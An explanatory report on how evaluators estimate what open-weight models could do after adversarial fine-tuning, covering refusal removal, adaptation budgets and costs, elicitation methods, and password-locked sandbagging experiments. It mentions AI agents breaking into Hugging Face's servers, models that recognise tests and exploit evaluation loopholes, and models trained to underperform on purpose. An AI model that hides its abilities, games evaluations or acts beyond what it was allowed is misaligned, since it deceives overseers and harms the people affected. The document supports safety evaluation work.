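# Testing what open-weight AI models could do after fine-tuning, before their release

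## What is being tested, and why before release

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and the Chinese companies Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Z.AI have all released such models. Anyone who downloads one can train it further, so its behaviour can change after release. Some evaluators therefore also test a modified copy before the model is released. They use a stated amount of computing, money, data, skill and time (the adaptation budget) to make the model more capable in a dangerous field, then measure what the resulting copy (the adapted model) can do.

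### Weights and their publication

A language model converts text into numbers, passes them through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers it multiplies by, and the largest models have more than a trillion of them. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps until the model's predictions fit its training data. The weights store both the model's knowledge of chemistry and its tendency to refuse some requests about chemistry.

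The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines and gives access through an interface, where it can screen requests, watch for abuse and ban accounts. A developer that publishes the weights loses that control. It can ship filters with them, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that users can trivially switch these off. Safeguards trained into the weights are a little harder to remove, but the researchers judge that enough further training on enough data can undo them in any model, so a developer can only hope to make that work laborious. Most people who want an unguarded model don't need to do the work, because somebody else has already uploaded one. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, a search for "abliterated", a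 label for models altered so that they stop refusing, returns more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face, the most popular public site for sharing them.

A developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this with gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights later that year and which was being downloaded from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had had a comparable fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone use it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed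 model at any time but can never reverse that decision. A test run after publication might give the same result as one run before, but it would come too late to inform the decision to release.

Holding every model back would avoid the problem but lose the benefits of open weights. People can run open-weight models on private hardware, so their data stays with them, and can adapt them to a neglected language or a specialist trade. Safety researchers can study the models' internals. Open weights can also help defenders respond to cyberattacks. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, guardrails on leading closed models blocked Hugging Face's attempts at reverse engineering, and CBS News reports that the company turned to open-weight models to help investigate. A pre-release test is useful because releasing a dangerous model and withholding a safe one can both do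 harm.

The stakes of a release depend partly on how good open models are, and they currently trail closed ones by months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated an average lag of four months from January to late May 2026 on its Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks. The lag rises to six months if the open model's estimated score must exceed the closed model's rather than be statistically compatible with it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used another composite index and found that on 3 December the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag looks somewhat larger in computer security. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured it at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, compared with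 6 to 10 for most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry put it at 6 to 7 months that October in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. For general ability, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gave a longer estimate, placing DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Epoch AI thinks its own estimate may be too low, since open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed laboratories do not always release their best models.

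### Forms of adaptation

Those lags were measured by comparing models more or less as their developers released them. Adaptation is any change after release that alters what a model can or will do. Most forms of adaptation are kinds of fine-tuning, or further training of an already trained model.

In supervised fine-tuning, the person adapting the model collects prompts and good answers, and training adjusts the weights until the model produces similar answers. A small dataset can have a large effect on the model's manner or its willingness to comply with requests. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training, and in which ordinary, harmless datasets unintentionally weakened it.

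Full fine-tuning lets every weight move, which for a large model takes a great deal of memory. Low-rank fine-tuning, usually known as LoRA, is the cheaper variant. It freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added parameters. Take one grid of weights, W, with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, so a million numbers in all. The adapter leaves W alone and adds to it the product of two thin grids, B with 1,000 rows and 10 columns and A with 10 rows and 1,000 columns:

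W′ = W + BA

B and A together hold 20,000 numbers, two per cent of the original million, and training changes only those. But BA can express only some of the changes that full fine-tuning could make to W, and whoever fine-tunes the model still needs a machine large enough to run all of it.

Reinforcement learning, another kind of fine-tuning, needs no worked answers. The model attempts a task many times, a grader (often a program) scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The method suits fields where checking a solution is easier than writing one, such as programming, where a computer can automatically check whether code does what the task required. The model may find solutions that none of its trainers knew. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of computing because the model has to generate every attempt it learns from.

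Pretraining is the first and longest stage of a model's training, in which it learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection. Further pretraining resumes this stage with specialist text. This is the natural way to supply facts that a model never had, and Casper and colleagues point to evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge during pretraining.

An adapter can also work without changing the weights. One way is to build a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it memory, repeated attempts and tools, such as a search engine or a place to run code and read the error messages. Another is to use more computation on each answer. Users of closed models can do some of this within the provider's limits. Downloaded weights have no such limits, and a serious adapter would combine a scaffold with one or more kinds of training.

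### Three scores for one model

A single test score is not enough, as this invented example shows. Before release, a developer asks its new model 100 hard questions about laboratory biology. The model refuses every question and scores 0. Evaluators then carry out refusal removal, which means training a copy to stop declining requests, without aiming to teach it anything new. That copy scores 40. Finally, they train the copy on biology, and it scores 48.

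| Version of the model | Invented score |
|---|---|
| As released, refusing every question | 0 |
| With refusals removed | 40 |
| After training in biology | 48 |

The first 40 points came from ability already in the weights but hidden by refusals, and only the last 8 came from the biology training. Treating the 0 as a measure of ability would make the weights seem harmless, and crediting the biology training with the whole rise from 0 to 48 would overstate its effect sixfold. The two gaps also call for different responses. If most of the dangerous ability appears once refusals are removed, the adapter needs almost no skill, and more refusal training before release would do little good unless its effects survived fine-tuning. If the second gap is large, the outcome depends on the adapter's resources.

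The first gap, between a model's dangerous capability with safeguards intact and with them removed, varies widely between models. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that it widens as models get larger. It can also be close to zero when a model rarely refuses to begin with. AISI found its cyber tests of recent open-weight models "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, mainly in reverse engineering, and the testers got past this by retrying a few times. For a model like that, the first two scores are nearly the same, so a test of the released version already shows what removing refusals would have uncovered.

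The 40 in the example depends on elicitation, the effort to make a model show the most it can do on a test. With the same weights, clumsy prompts might have produced 30 and a good scaffold 45. Suppose the evaluators gave the first two versions a bare prompt, but gave the third tools and ten attempts per question. Some of the 8-point gain would then come from the tools and extra attempts. For a fair comparison, evaluators need to use the same scaffold and number of attempts for all three versions. Crude training to remove refusals can also slightly reduce a model's abilities, which would make the middle score too low and the domain training look more effective than it was.

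Tse and colleagues note that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a poor score may have a cause other than refusal or ignorance.

### Who runs the tests, and what the result answers

Before publication the developer holds the weights, so nobody outside can fine-tune the model unless the developer arranges it. The best-known case of a developer testing this way is OpenAI's 2025 work on gpt-oss, which it called malicious fine-tuning. Government institutes and independent researchers do much of the other testing, often after the weights are out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model performed significantly below the most recent frontier models on cyber tests. Moonshot had not yet released the model as open weights, but the assessment did not test what it could do after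 fine-tuning. Neither did the cyber measurements that AISI published in July. AISI did no specific elicitation for them, and it says its setup probably underestimates slightly what the open models could do.

Tests of adapted models have concentrated on biology and cyber. Lack of expertise is one of the things that stops malicious people from making biological weapons, and the worry is that a model might supply that expertise. Cyber ability is easier to test directly, because an attack on a simulated network either works or fails. AISI's cyber tests have two parts. The first is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from work for a technically minded novice to work for someone with ten years in the field, with five attempts at each. In the second, the model must attack simulated networks from start to finish. The best described of these has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that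 it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The networks have no active defenders, so success on them is weaker evidence that a model could attack a well-guarded company than a neglected one. Outside test networks, GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.AI, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each, according to a study of October 2026 listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

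A provider of a closed model can fairly assess the system as it will run, with its refusals and monitoring in place. For an open-weight model, Tse and colleagues argue that the provider should assess the capability a well-resourced outsider could extract through fine-tuning, and they treat such worst-case tests as a necessary step before release. They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and for Z.AI. The standard would apply to Z.AI, one of their employers, because it publishes frontier open-weight models.

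Such a test estimates how capable a model someone could produce from these weights with a given amount of resources. To use the result in a decision, the developer has to compare it with something. One option is a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the rules require more safeguards. With a threshold of 45, the invented model passes as released and with its refusals removed, but fails after training, when it scores 48. Another option is to compare the result with what people can already get, since a score of 48 matters less if a model that anyone can download already scores 50. The risk that a release adds to what already exists is its marginal risk. Both comparisons depend on the resources used in the test. The evaluators reached 48 with a certain number of chips, certain data and a certain number of weeks. A team with ten times as much might reach 49 or 70, and the developer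 can't tell which from the three scores.

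## Setting the adaptation budget

Evaluators need to fix the adaptation budget before they start training. They first judge who might adapt the model and what those people could spend, and then turn that judgement into numbers.

Computer security specialists similarly rate a system by its work factor, the computational effort an attacker needs to break it, and ask whether a realistic attacker could supply that much. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) describes this practice and proposes rating language models the same way. Its experiments use prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests, but its method of counting computation also works for fine-tuning.

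### Who might adapt the model

Tse and colleagues distinguish four types of actor. Ordinary users do not change the weights and rely on existing software, published jailbreaks (prompts that get round refusals) and other ready-made bypass tools. Skilled developers have a single server and publicly available tools for LoRA and other fine-tuning. Professional teams have the engineers for full fine-tuning and for building agents around the model. Well-resourced actors have expertise, proprietary data, money and computing power comparable to those of a team that develops such models.

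The framework doesn't set budgets for these types, so an evaluator has to supply them. The guesses here count computing power in H100s, the Nvidia chips on which OpenAI trained gpt-oss. A skilled developer might have eight H100s for a month and public datasets. A professional team might have 64 for three months, several engineers, and data it can buy or generate. A well-resourced actor might have 1,000 for six months, its own biologists or hackers, and unpublished results. Ordinary users spend nothing on training, but they need a machine to run the model. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model fits on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one runs in 16 gigabytes.

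Even an evaluator concerned only with ordinary users has to budget for what professional teams can do, because ordinary users can download models that such a team has already stripped of safeguards. Tse and colleagues consider this interaction between actors more important than any one type of actor. They also expect misuse of the largest models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because even running such a model takes substantial computing power and skill. These positions are compatible because modified weights can be copied for free, but anyone who downloads them still needs the hardware to run them.

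Some people upload models with their refusals removed, but a group that had trained a model for a particular attack would have reason to keep it private. An evaluator could therefore assume that everyone gets refusal removal for free, and reserve the larger budget for actors who could pay for training in a dangerous field themselves. This approach would underestimate the danger to the extent that specialised models leak.

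### What a training run costs

Language models process text in tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. Running a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. Ehghaghi and colleagues use the standard estimate that a backward pass costs about twice as much as a forward one, so training takes six operations per parameter per token:

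C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the total number of operations (FLOP), N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The formula omits some of the computation that relates distant parts of a text to each other, so it underestimates C for very long texts.

Low-rank fine-tuning takes about a third less arithmetic than full fine-tuning and saves a much larger share of the memory. About half of the backward pass carries the error back through the layers, and the other half calculates the changes to the weights. Freezing the original weights removes most of the second calculation, which reduces the total to about 4 × N × D.

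N can be far smaller than the size of the model. gpt-oss-120b is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that its layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts. Each layer has 128, and a routing component picks four of them for each token. The model has 116.8 billion parameters but uses only 5.1 billion, its active parameters, on any one token. Training it on 100 million tokens takes about

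6 × (5.1 × 10⁹) × 10⁸ ≈ 3.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

A model of the same size that used every parameter for every token would need 23 times as much.

Memory use still depends on the total number of parameters, because the machine has to hold all the experts, including those it isn't using. A common setup for full fine-tuning needs about 16 bytes per parameter, since it stores gradients and running averages as well as the weights. For gpt-oss-120b that comes to 1.9 terabytes, or at least 24 H100s. The skilled developer with eight H100s would have more than enough compute for full fine-tuning but too little memory, though low-rank fine-tuning would fit.

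Reinforcement learning takes more compute than supervised fine-tuning because it involves many more tokens. For 1,000 problems, each with a worked answer of 20,000 tokens, one pass of supervised fine-tuning covers 20 million tokens at 6 × N FLOP each. In reinforcement learning, the model might make 16 attempts at each problem, which at the same length comes to 320 million tokens. Each token takes 2 × N FLOP to generate and another 6 × N to train on, so one pass over the same problems takes about 21 times as many FLOP. This length is realistic for a reasoning model, since gpt-oss-20b averaged more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning per problem on AIME, a mathematics competition.

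Many of those tokens teach the model very little. Common methods train the model by comparing its attempts at the same problem, so problems it always or never solves provide no training signal. The simplest versions give a whole 20,000-token attempt a single score. Generating text also uses chips inefficiently, because the model produces each attempt one token at a time and the chip spends much of each step fetching weights from memory. If the attempts involve tools, the chips may sit idle while a web page loads or a program finishes. Reinforcement learning therefore takes even more chip time than its FLOP count suggests.

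### From FLOP to dollars

At the precision commonly used for training, an H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion operations a second. Real runs achieve only part of that, because chips wait for data and for one another. Evaluators often assume a utilisation of 40 per cent, which gives

990 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour.

The 100-million-token run above would then take a little over two H100-hours.

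The rental price is less certain. According to Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA A100 H100 and B200 rental prices rise*, an H100 cost just under $2 an hour at the start of 2026. By 28 November it cost $2.95, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, the 100-million-token run costs about $6.

Prices also differ on any given day. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The two measures use different data and cover different periods, so the gap isn't simply a discount. One cloud company, Nebius, raised its on-demand price from $3.85 to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. A newer chip doesn't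 necessarily save money. In late November Nvidia's B200 rented for $9.52 an hour, more than three times the price of an H100, but it does only a little over twice as much arithmetic in that time at the same precision.

The table applies the $2.95 price to the guesses about the four actors. Its last column compares each budget with the 2.1 million H100-hours that OpenAI gives for training gpt-oss-120b.

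| Actor | Assumed computing | H100-hours | Rent | FLOP at 40% utilisation | Share of original run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | None for training | 0 | $0 | 0 | 0% |
| Skilled developer | 8 H100s for 30 days | 5,760 | $17,000 | 8 × 10²¹ | 0.3% |
| Professional team | 64 H100s for 90 days | 138,240 | $408,000 | 2 × 10²³ | 7% |
| Well-resourced actor | 1,000 H100s for 180 days | 4,320,000 | $12.7 million | 6 × 10²⁴ | 206% |

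The professional team has 24 times as much compute as the skilled developer, and the well-resourced actor has 31 times as much as the team. Planning for the wrong one would matter much more than even a doubling of the rental price.

### A seven-figure budget for gpt-oss-120b

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show how loose a stated budget can be. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagine an adversary with technical expertise, strong reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect data in a dangerous field, and a large computing budget, such as seven figures in US dollars for chip time. They assume this adversary could do substantial further training but lacks the expertise and computing power to build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

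Seven figures can mean anything from $1 million to just under $10 million. At $2 an hour, $1 million rents 500,000 H100-hours, or about 7 × 10²³ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. That is about a quarter of the 2.1 million hours in the original run, while $10 million would pay for more than twice the original run. At the other prices quoted above, the same money buys less:

| Price per H100-hour | H100-hours for $1 million | Share of original run | Cost of renting 2.1 million hours |
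|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 (about the price in early 2026) | 500,000 | 24% | $4.2 million |
| $2.74 (completed rentals, October) | 365,000 | 17% | $5.8 million |
| $2.95 (late November) | 339,000 | 16% | $6.2 million |
| $3.53 (median advertised, October) | 283,000 | 13% | $7.4 million |
| $4.50 (Nebius on demand, October) | 222,000 | 11% | $9.5 million |

At every price in the table, a budget at the top of the seven-figure range would cover the whole original training run. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the adversary lacks the computing power to train such a model. An adversary with $9 million could rent enough chips at most of these prices, so the obstacle would have to be expertise, data, or the cost of the experiments before the successful run. The 2.1 million hours cover a training run but not the staff, data and research behind it.

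The cost of building a comparable model also suggests a sensible upper limit for an adaptation budget. Someone who can afford to build such a model gains less from the release, so a test with a larger budget would partly measure what they could do without it. The cost of building one is well above the $6.2 million of rent, though nobody outside OpenAI can say by how much.

Comparing hours is safer here than comparing FLOP, because the model card doesn't give a utilisation rate and describes the training data only as "trillions of tokens". If OpenAI's chips had run at 40 per cent utilisation, 2.1 million hours would have been enough to train on nearly 100 trillion tokens, which seems high. At 10 per cent, the figure falls to about 24 trillion. Mixture-of-experts models often run at low utilisation because the chips have to pass tokens back and forth between experts. If an adapter's chips also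 ran at 10 per cent, $1 million at $2 an hour would buy less than 2 × 10²³ FLOP. That would still be about a quarter of the original run's compute, provided the adapter used the chips about as efficiently as OpenAI had.

### Dollars, FLOP, steps and shares

A budget in dollars is the easiest to connect to an actor, since people know roughly what a criminal group or a government department can spend. But the amount of compute it buys changes with the market. In late November 2026, $1 million rented about a third fewer H100-hours than at the start of the year. Some actors don't pay the market price because they own chips, work somewhere that does, or steal access. A dollar figure is also ambiguous unless the evaluators say whether it includes salaries and data. Wallace and colleagues' seven-figure budget covers only chip time.

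A budget set in FLOP doesn't depend on market prices. Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer FLOP because the count also doesn't depend on the chip, the software or how the machine batches its work, all of which can change the elapsed time by orders of magnitude. Anyone who knows the hardware and the contract terms can convert FLOP into hours, energy or money. Laws that set compute thresholds use the same unit. But a FLOP count doesn't show how much memory the work needed, how long the chips stood idle, or whether the training improved the model, since the thousandth pass over a stale dataset takes as many FLOP as the first pass over a good one of the same size.

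Researchers who study safeguards often count training steps, where one step is one update to the weights. Tse and colleagues write that a few steps of fine-tuning can often remove a safeguard. The compute a step takes depends on how much data goes into it. On gpt-oss-120b, a supervised step with 32 examples of 1,000 tokens each takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP. A reinforcement-learning step with 100 problems and 16 attempts at each, at 20,000 tokens an attempt, takes more than 1,300 times as much compute. Step counts are therefore a poor way to compare one laboratory's test with another's, though they work well for tracking progress within one run, which is how Wallace and colleagues use them to plot their biology training.

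Evaluators can also set the budget as a percentage of the compute used in the original training. The budget then grows with the model, but the same percentage can represent people or organisations with very different resources. One per cent of gpt-oss-120b's training run is 21,000 H100-hours, or about $62,000 at late-November prices. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b needed almost ten times fewer hours, so one per cent of its run costs a little over $6,000, which an individual could afford. For a model trained with a hundred times as much compute as gpt-oss-120b, one per cent would cost $6.2 million, which only a rich organisation could afford. Evaluators also cannot calculate the budget when a developer keeps its training compute secret.

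The safest course is to state the budget in both dollars and FLOP, along with the chip, price, utilisation and number of tokens, so that readers can make their own conversions.

Compute used after training belongs in the budget too. An attempt of 20,000 tokens with gpt-oss-120b takes only about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so even thousands of attempts take little compute. The risk of getting caught may limit an attacker more. Wallace and colleagues note that a well-resourced attacker might make hundreds of attempts in a sandbox, for example while searching public code for flaws, but that needing so many would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system.

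### Failed runs and searches

Few training runs work the first time. The evaluators have to choose settings, such as how far each step moves the weights, and a bad choice can fail to improve the model or even damage it. At $2.95 an hour, $1 million rents 339,000 H100-hours. If the evaluators try 64 combinations of settings, each in a pilot run one-twentieth as long as the final run, the pilots use as much computing as 3.2 final runs. If one full-length run also fails, the budget has to cover the equivalent of 5.2 full-length runs, including the successful one, which gets about 65,000 H100-hours, or $192,000.

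The evaluators could accurately report the cost of this test as $1 million, including the search for settings that work, or as $192,000 for the final run alone. The better figure depends on whether a real adapter would have to repeat the search. Wallace and colleagues used the same reinforcement-learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, so they started with know-how that an outsider would have to buy or rediscover. For that outsider, the $1 million figure is more realistic and might be too low. But once somebody publishes settings that work, anyone who copies them pays only for the final run.

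How much someone adapting a model must search for methods and settings that work also depends on their aim. Wallace and colleagues found that mild tuning of the settings was enough to bring gpt-oss's refusals of unsafe prompts close to zero while preserving its general ability. To improve its cyber skills, they tried supervised fine-tuning and various ways of using repeated attempts, but none raised scores by more than four percentage points. An outsider with the same aim wouldn't know in advance which methods to skip.

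Searches and failures also complicate the comparison with the original run. An adaptation budget normally has to cover them, whereas the 2.1 million hours cover only the successful training run. A budget equal to 16 per cent of those hours may therefore allow a final run equal to only 3 per cent of them, as in this example.

### When data and skill run out first

For a model as cheap to train as gpt-oss-120b, computing may be the smallest expense. If specialists write 5,000 worked answers, spending an hour on each at $100 an hour, the answers cost $500,000. If each answer is 1,000 tokens long and the evaluators go through the set three times, the model trains on 15 million tokens. By the formula, this takes about a third of an H100-hour, or $1. Loading the model, testing it and searching for good settings would add to the computing bill, but even a thousandfold increase would bring it to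 only 0.2 per cent of the cost of the answers.

In reinforcement learning, evaluators would run out of tasks that a grader can score reliably long before they ran out of money for chips. Wallace and colleagues had 264 cyber challenges for training. At 16 attempts per challenge and 20,000 tokens per attempt, one pass through the set would take about seven H100-hours, allowing for the inefficiency of generating text, and would cost about $20. A budget of $1 million would pay for nearly 50,000 passes. Even if longer attempts and slow tools made each pass a hundred times as expensive, the budget would cover almost 500, and by then the model would probably have learned all it could from those challenges.

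Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ran into this limit. They describe their data as relatively small and incomplete, because experts in the field must carefully select data for the most advanced abilities. For example, they had many cryptography challenges but no real zero-days (flaws that a program's maker doesn't yet know about), and more chips would not have filled that gap.

Data also takes skill to assemble. Wallace and colleagues note that building some of their biology datasets probably required more expertise than a novice has, so their model is likely better than one a novice could make alone. They consider this useful for estimating the most that gpt-oss could do for a novice. But a state laboratory with unpublished results could train on material that OpenAI never had. The test may have used too little data to show what such a laboratory could do, even if it used enough computing.

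Skill has no natural unit, but evaluators can at least record who did the work and for how long (for instance, four machine-learning engineers and two virologists for eight weeks), and what software and data they started with. This measure is rough because two teams of the same size can get quite different results. It is still more informative than a dollar figure, which does not distinguish a novice with a rich backer from a team that has trained such models before.

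Even with enough money, evaluators may not have enough time. A developer with only eight H100s would need almost five years to use the 339,000 H100-hours that $1 million can rent, while a cluster of 512 would take four weeks. Adding chips helps less with reinforcement learning, because each round of attempts should come from a model that has learned from the earlier rounds. Evaluators must finish before the planned release, whereas someone adapting the released model can keep working for years as training gets cheaper.

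## Choosing how to adapt the model

A model can fail a test because it refuses to answer, answers in a form the grader can't read, has had too little training on that kind of task, or lacks the relevant facts. Each problem needs a different remedy, so evaluators should read a sample of the failed answers before they train the model.

The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for testing models at the upper limit of their abilities, and points out that people can improve a trained model in many ways, from careful prompts to outside tools. METR (2024), a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, wrote an example protocol for risks from autonomous systems, but suggests its guidelines on elicitation could help with any evaluation that depends on a model's capabilities.

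### Removing refusals first

Evaluators remove refusals first because refusals hide every other kind of failure. Refusals also hinder later training, because reinforcement learning has nothing to reward if the model refuses every attempt. According to The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the Financial Times removed the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware.

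Training a model not to refuse can make it comply with requests, but it may still answer them badly. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) trained several models to comply with harmful requests. Other researchers had secretly trained two of these models to underperform on tests. Refusals fell almost to zero, but no model's test scores improved, and on most tasks they dropped significantly.

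Taylor and colleagues point out that earlier researchers who recovered hidden abilities with this kind of training often used data much closer to the tests. Some of the apparent effect of removing refusals may therefore have come from practice in the subject. An evaluator who wants to measure willingness alone should train the model on requests from outside the tested field, then check the refusal rate and the scores on unrelated tasks.

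### What each method can add

Once the model complies, its remaining failures should guide the choice of method.

| Method | What it can add | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal removal | Willingness | Very little | The model complies but answers badly, or loses general ability |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Format and some skill | Good worked answers | The answers are poor, or the model can't imitate them |
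| Reinforcement learning | Skill | Computing and a reliable grader | The model almost never succeeds at the start |
| Further pretraining | Knowledge | Specialist text | Text is scarce, or the model gets worse at following instructions |
| Tools and scaffolds | Access to facts, feedback on errors | Engineers' time | The model uses the tools badly |
| More computation per answer | More chances to succeed | Computing for every answer | Nobody can pick out the right answer |

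Supervised fine-tuning suits a model that nearly has the ability already and needs examples of good answers. Taylor and colleagues note that these examples can be hard to get for reasoning models, which often develop their own style of working that another model's answers could disrupt. For open-ended work such as research, producing ideal answers may be impossible.

Reinforcement learning needs the model to succeed sometimes. If the model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

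1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts is 97 per cent when p is 20 per cent, but only 15 per cent when p is 1 per cent. When p is 0.1 per cent, it is 1.6 per cent, so only about 16 out of 1,000 such problems would produce a success for the training to reinforce. Making more attempts per problem helps, but requires proportionately more compute. Using easier problems, or doing some supervised fine-tuning first, may produce the first successes with less compute.

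Further pretraining can supply missing facts, and it need not take much computing. For example, 100,000 papers of 10,000 tokens each would total a billion tokens. Training gpt-oss-120b on them once would take about 21 H100-hours by the formula above, or a little over $60 at late-November prices. Collecting and cleaning the papers would cost far more. Plain documents also contain few instructions, so the model may get worse at following instructions and need more supervised fine-tuning before the test. Even then, it may recall a fact but be unable to apply it.

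A search tool can supply facts without any training. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model deliberately kept from learning about biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or paper. They think a model with expertise would plausibly search better than one without, as human experts do, but they know of no direct test of this in large models. Tools that run code let the model correct its own mistakes. Building a scaffold mostly takes engineers' time, and a badly built one can make a capable model fail because the model's commands are in the wrong format.

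More computation per answer can mean longer reasoning or more attempts. Evaluators often report the benefit of extra attempts as pass@k, the share of tasks the model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 10 per cent chance of success on each attempt has a 65 per cent chance of at least one success in ten. Extra attempts are more useful to a hacker, who can see whether an attack worked, than to a novice who has to choose among ten conflicting laboratory protocols. Taking the most common answer across attempts helps only if the right answer is the most common. If the model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and a particular wrong answer 40 per cent of the time, this method will usually pick the wrong one when there are many attempts.

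A serious test combines several of these methods. A model trained without a search engine may not use one well, so evaluators who plan to provide a search engine during testing should also provide it during training, as OpenAI did in its biology tests of gpt-oss. If evaluators add the methods one at a time and use the same questions throughout, they can see how much each method contributes.

Testers can't try every way of adapting a model. Casper and colleagues observe that even a standard fine-tuning run can vary in its algorithm, its length and how far each step moves the weights, and that the choice of data has a large effect. Researchers do not yet know which of these variations a test needs to include. Most studies of tampering have also focused on fine-tuning rather than other changes, such as merging two models or pruning parts of one.

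### Experiments with abilities hidden on purpose

Evaluators can't tell how much of an ordinary model's ability their methods have missed, because nobody knows its full ability. Some researchers address this problem by hiding an ability in a model and then trying to recover it.

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, did this with a password. They trained models to answer well when the prompt contained the password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password gave them a target, and they tried to reach it without using the password. The share of the hidden ability that a method recovers is

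(score after training − locked score) ÷ (score with password − locked score).

If a locked model scores 20, scores 60 with the password and reaches 50 after training, the method has recovered 75 per cent.

The main experiments covered programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explanations of mistakes in code. Most of the models had about 7 billion parameters. In programming, for example, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to imitate the poor answers of a 1-billion-parameter model. The researchers set aside 30 per cent of the problems in each subject for the recovery attempts and another 20 per cent for the final test.

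With supervised fine-tuning, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred, probably because one letter carries much less information than a worked solution. Training on one area of mathematics also unlocked the others. Some of this transfer occurred even when the researchers had locked different subjects with different passwords.

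The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the examples came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often well below their hidden ability, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens conclusions from tests such as Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. When the task was to explain code mistakes, fine-tuning on good reference explanations still left a large gap between the models' performance and their hidden ability. The gap almost closed when the demonstrations came from the model whose ability the researchers had hidden, but an evaluator of a new model would have no such demonstrations.

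Greenblatt and colleagues also tried methods that used only a judgement of whether each answer was correct. In one, the model answered 640 problems, the researchers trained it on the best 64 answers, and they repeated the process 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining mistakes. It did worse in mathematics, where the model being trained imitated a weak model so poor that it rarely produced a correct answer to learn from. Briefly applying supervised fine-tuning on mediocre demonstrations first often made the later training faster.

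These results may make recovery look easier than it usually is, because the researchers had trained the strong behaviour into the models, which may have made it easier to bring out than a natural ability. In a separate small experiment with 18-million-parameter models, those that had learned the password rule from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as those that learned it through later fine-tuning.

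Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) compared more methods in *The Elicitation Game*. They hid abilities with passwords and with circuit-breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity on chosen topics. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), both prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities, but only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Activation steering, which pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction, failed. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

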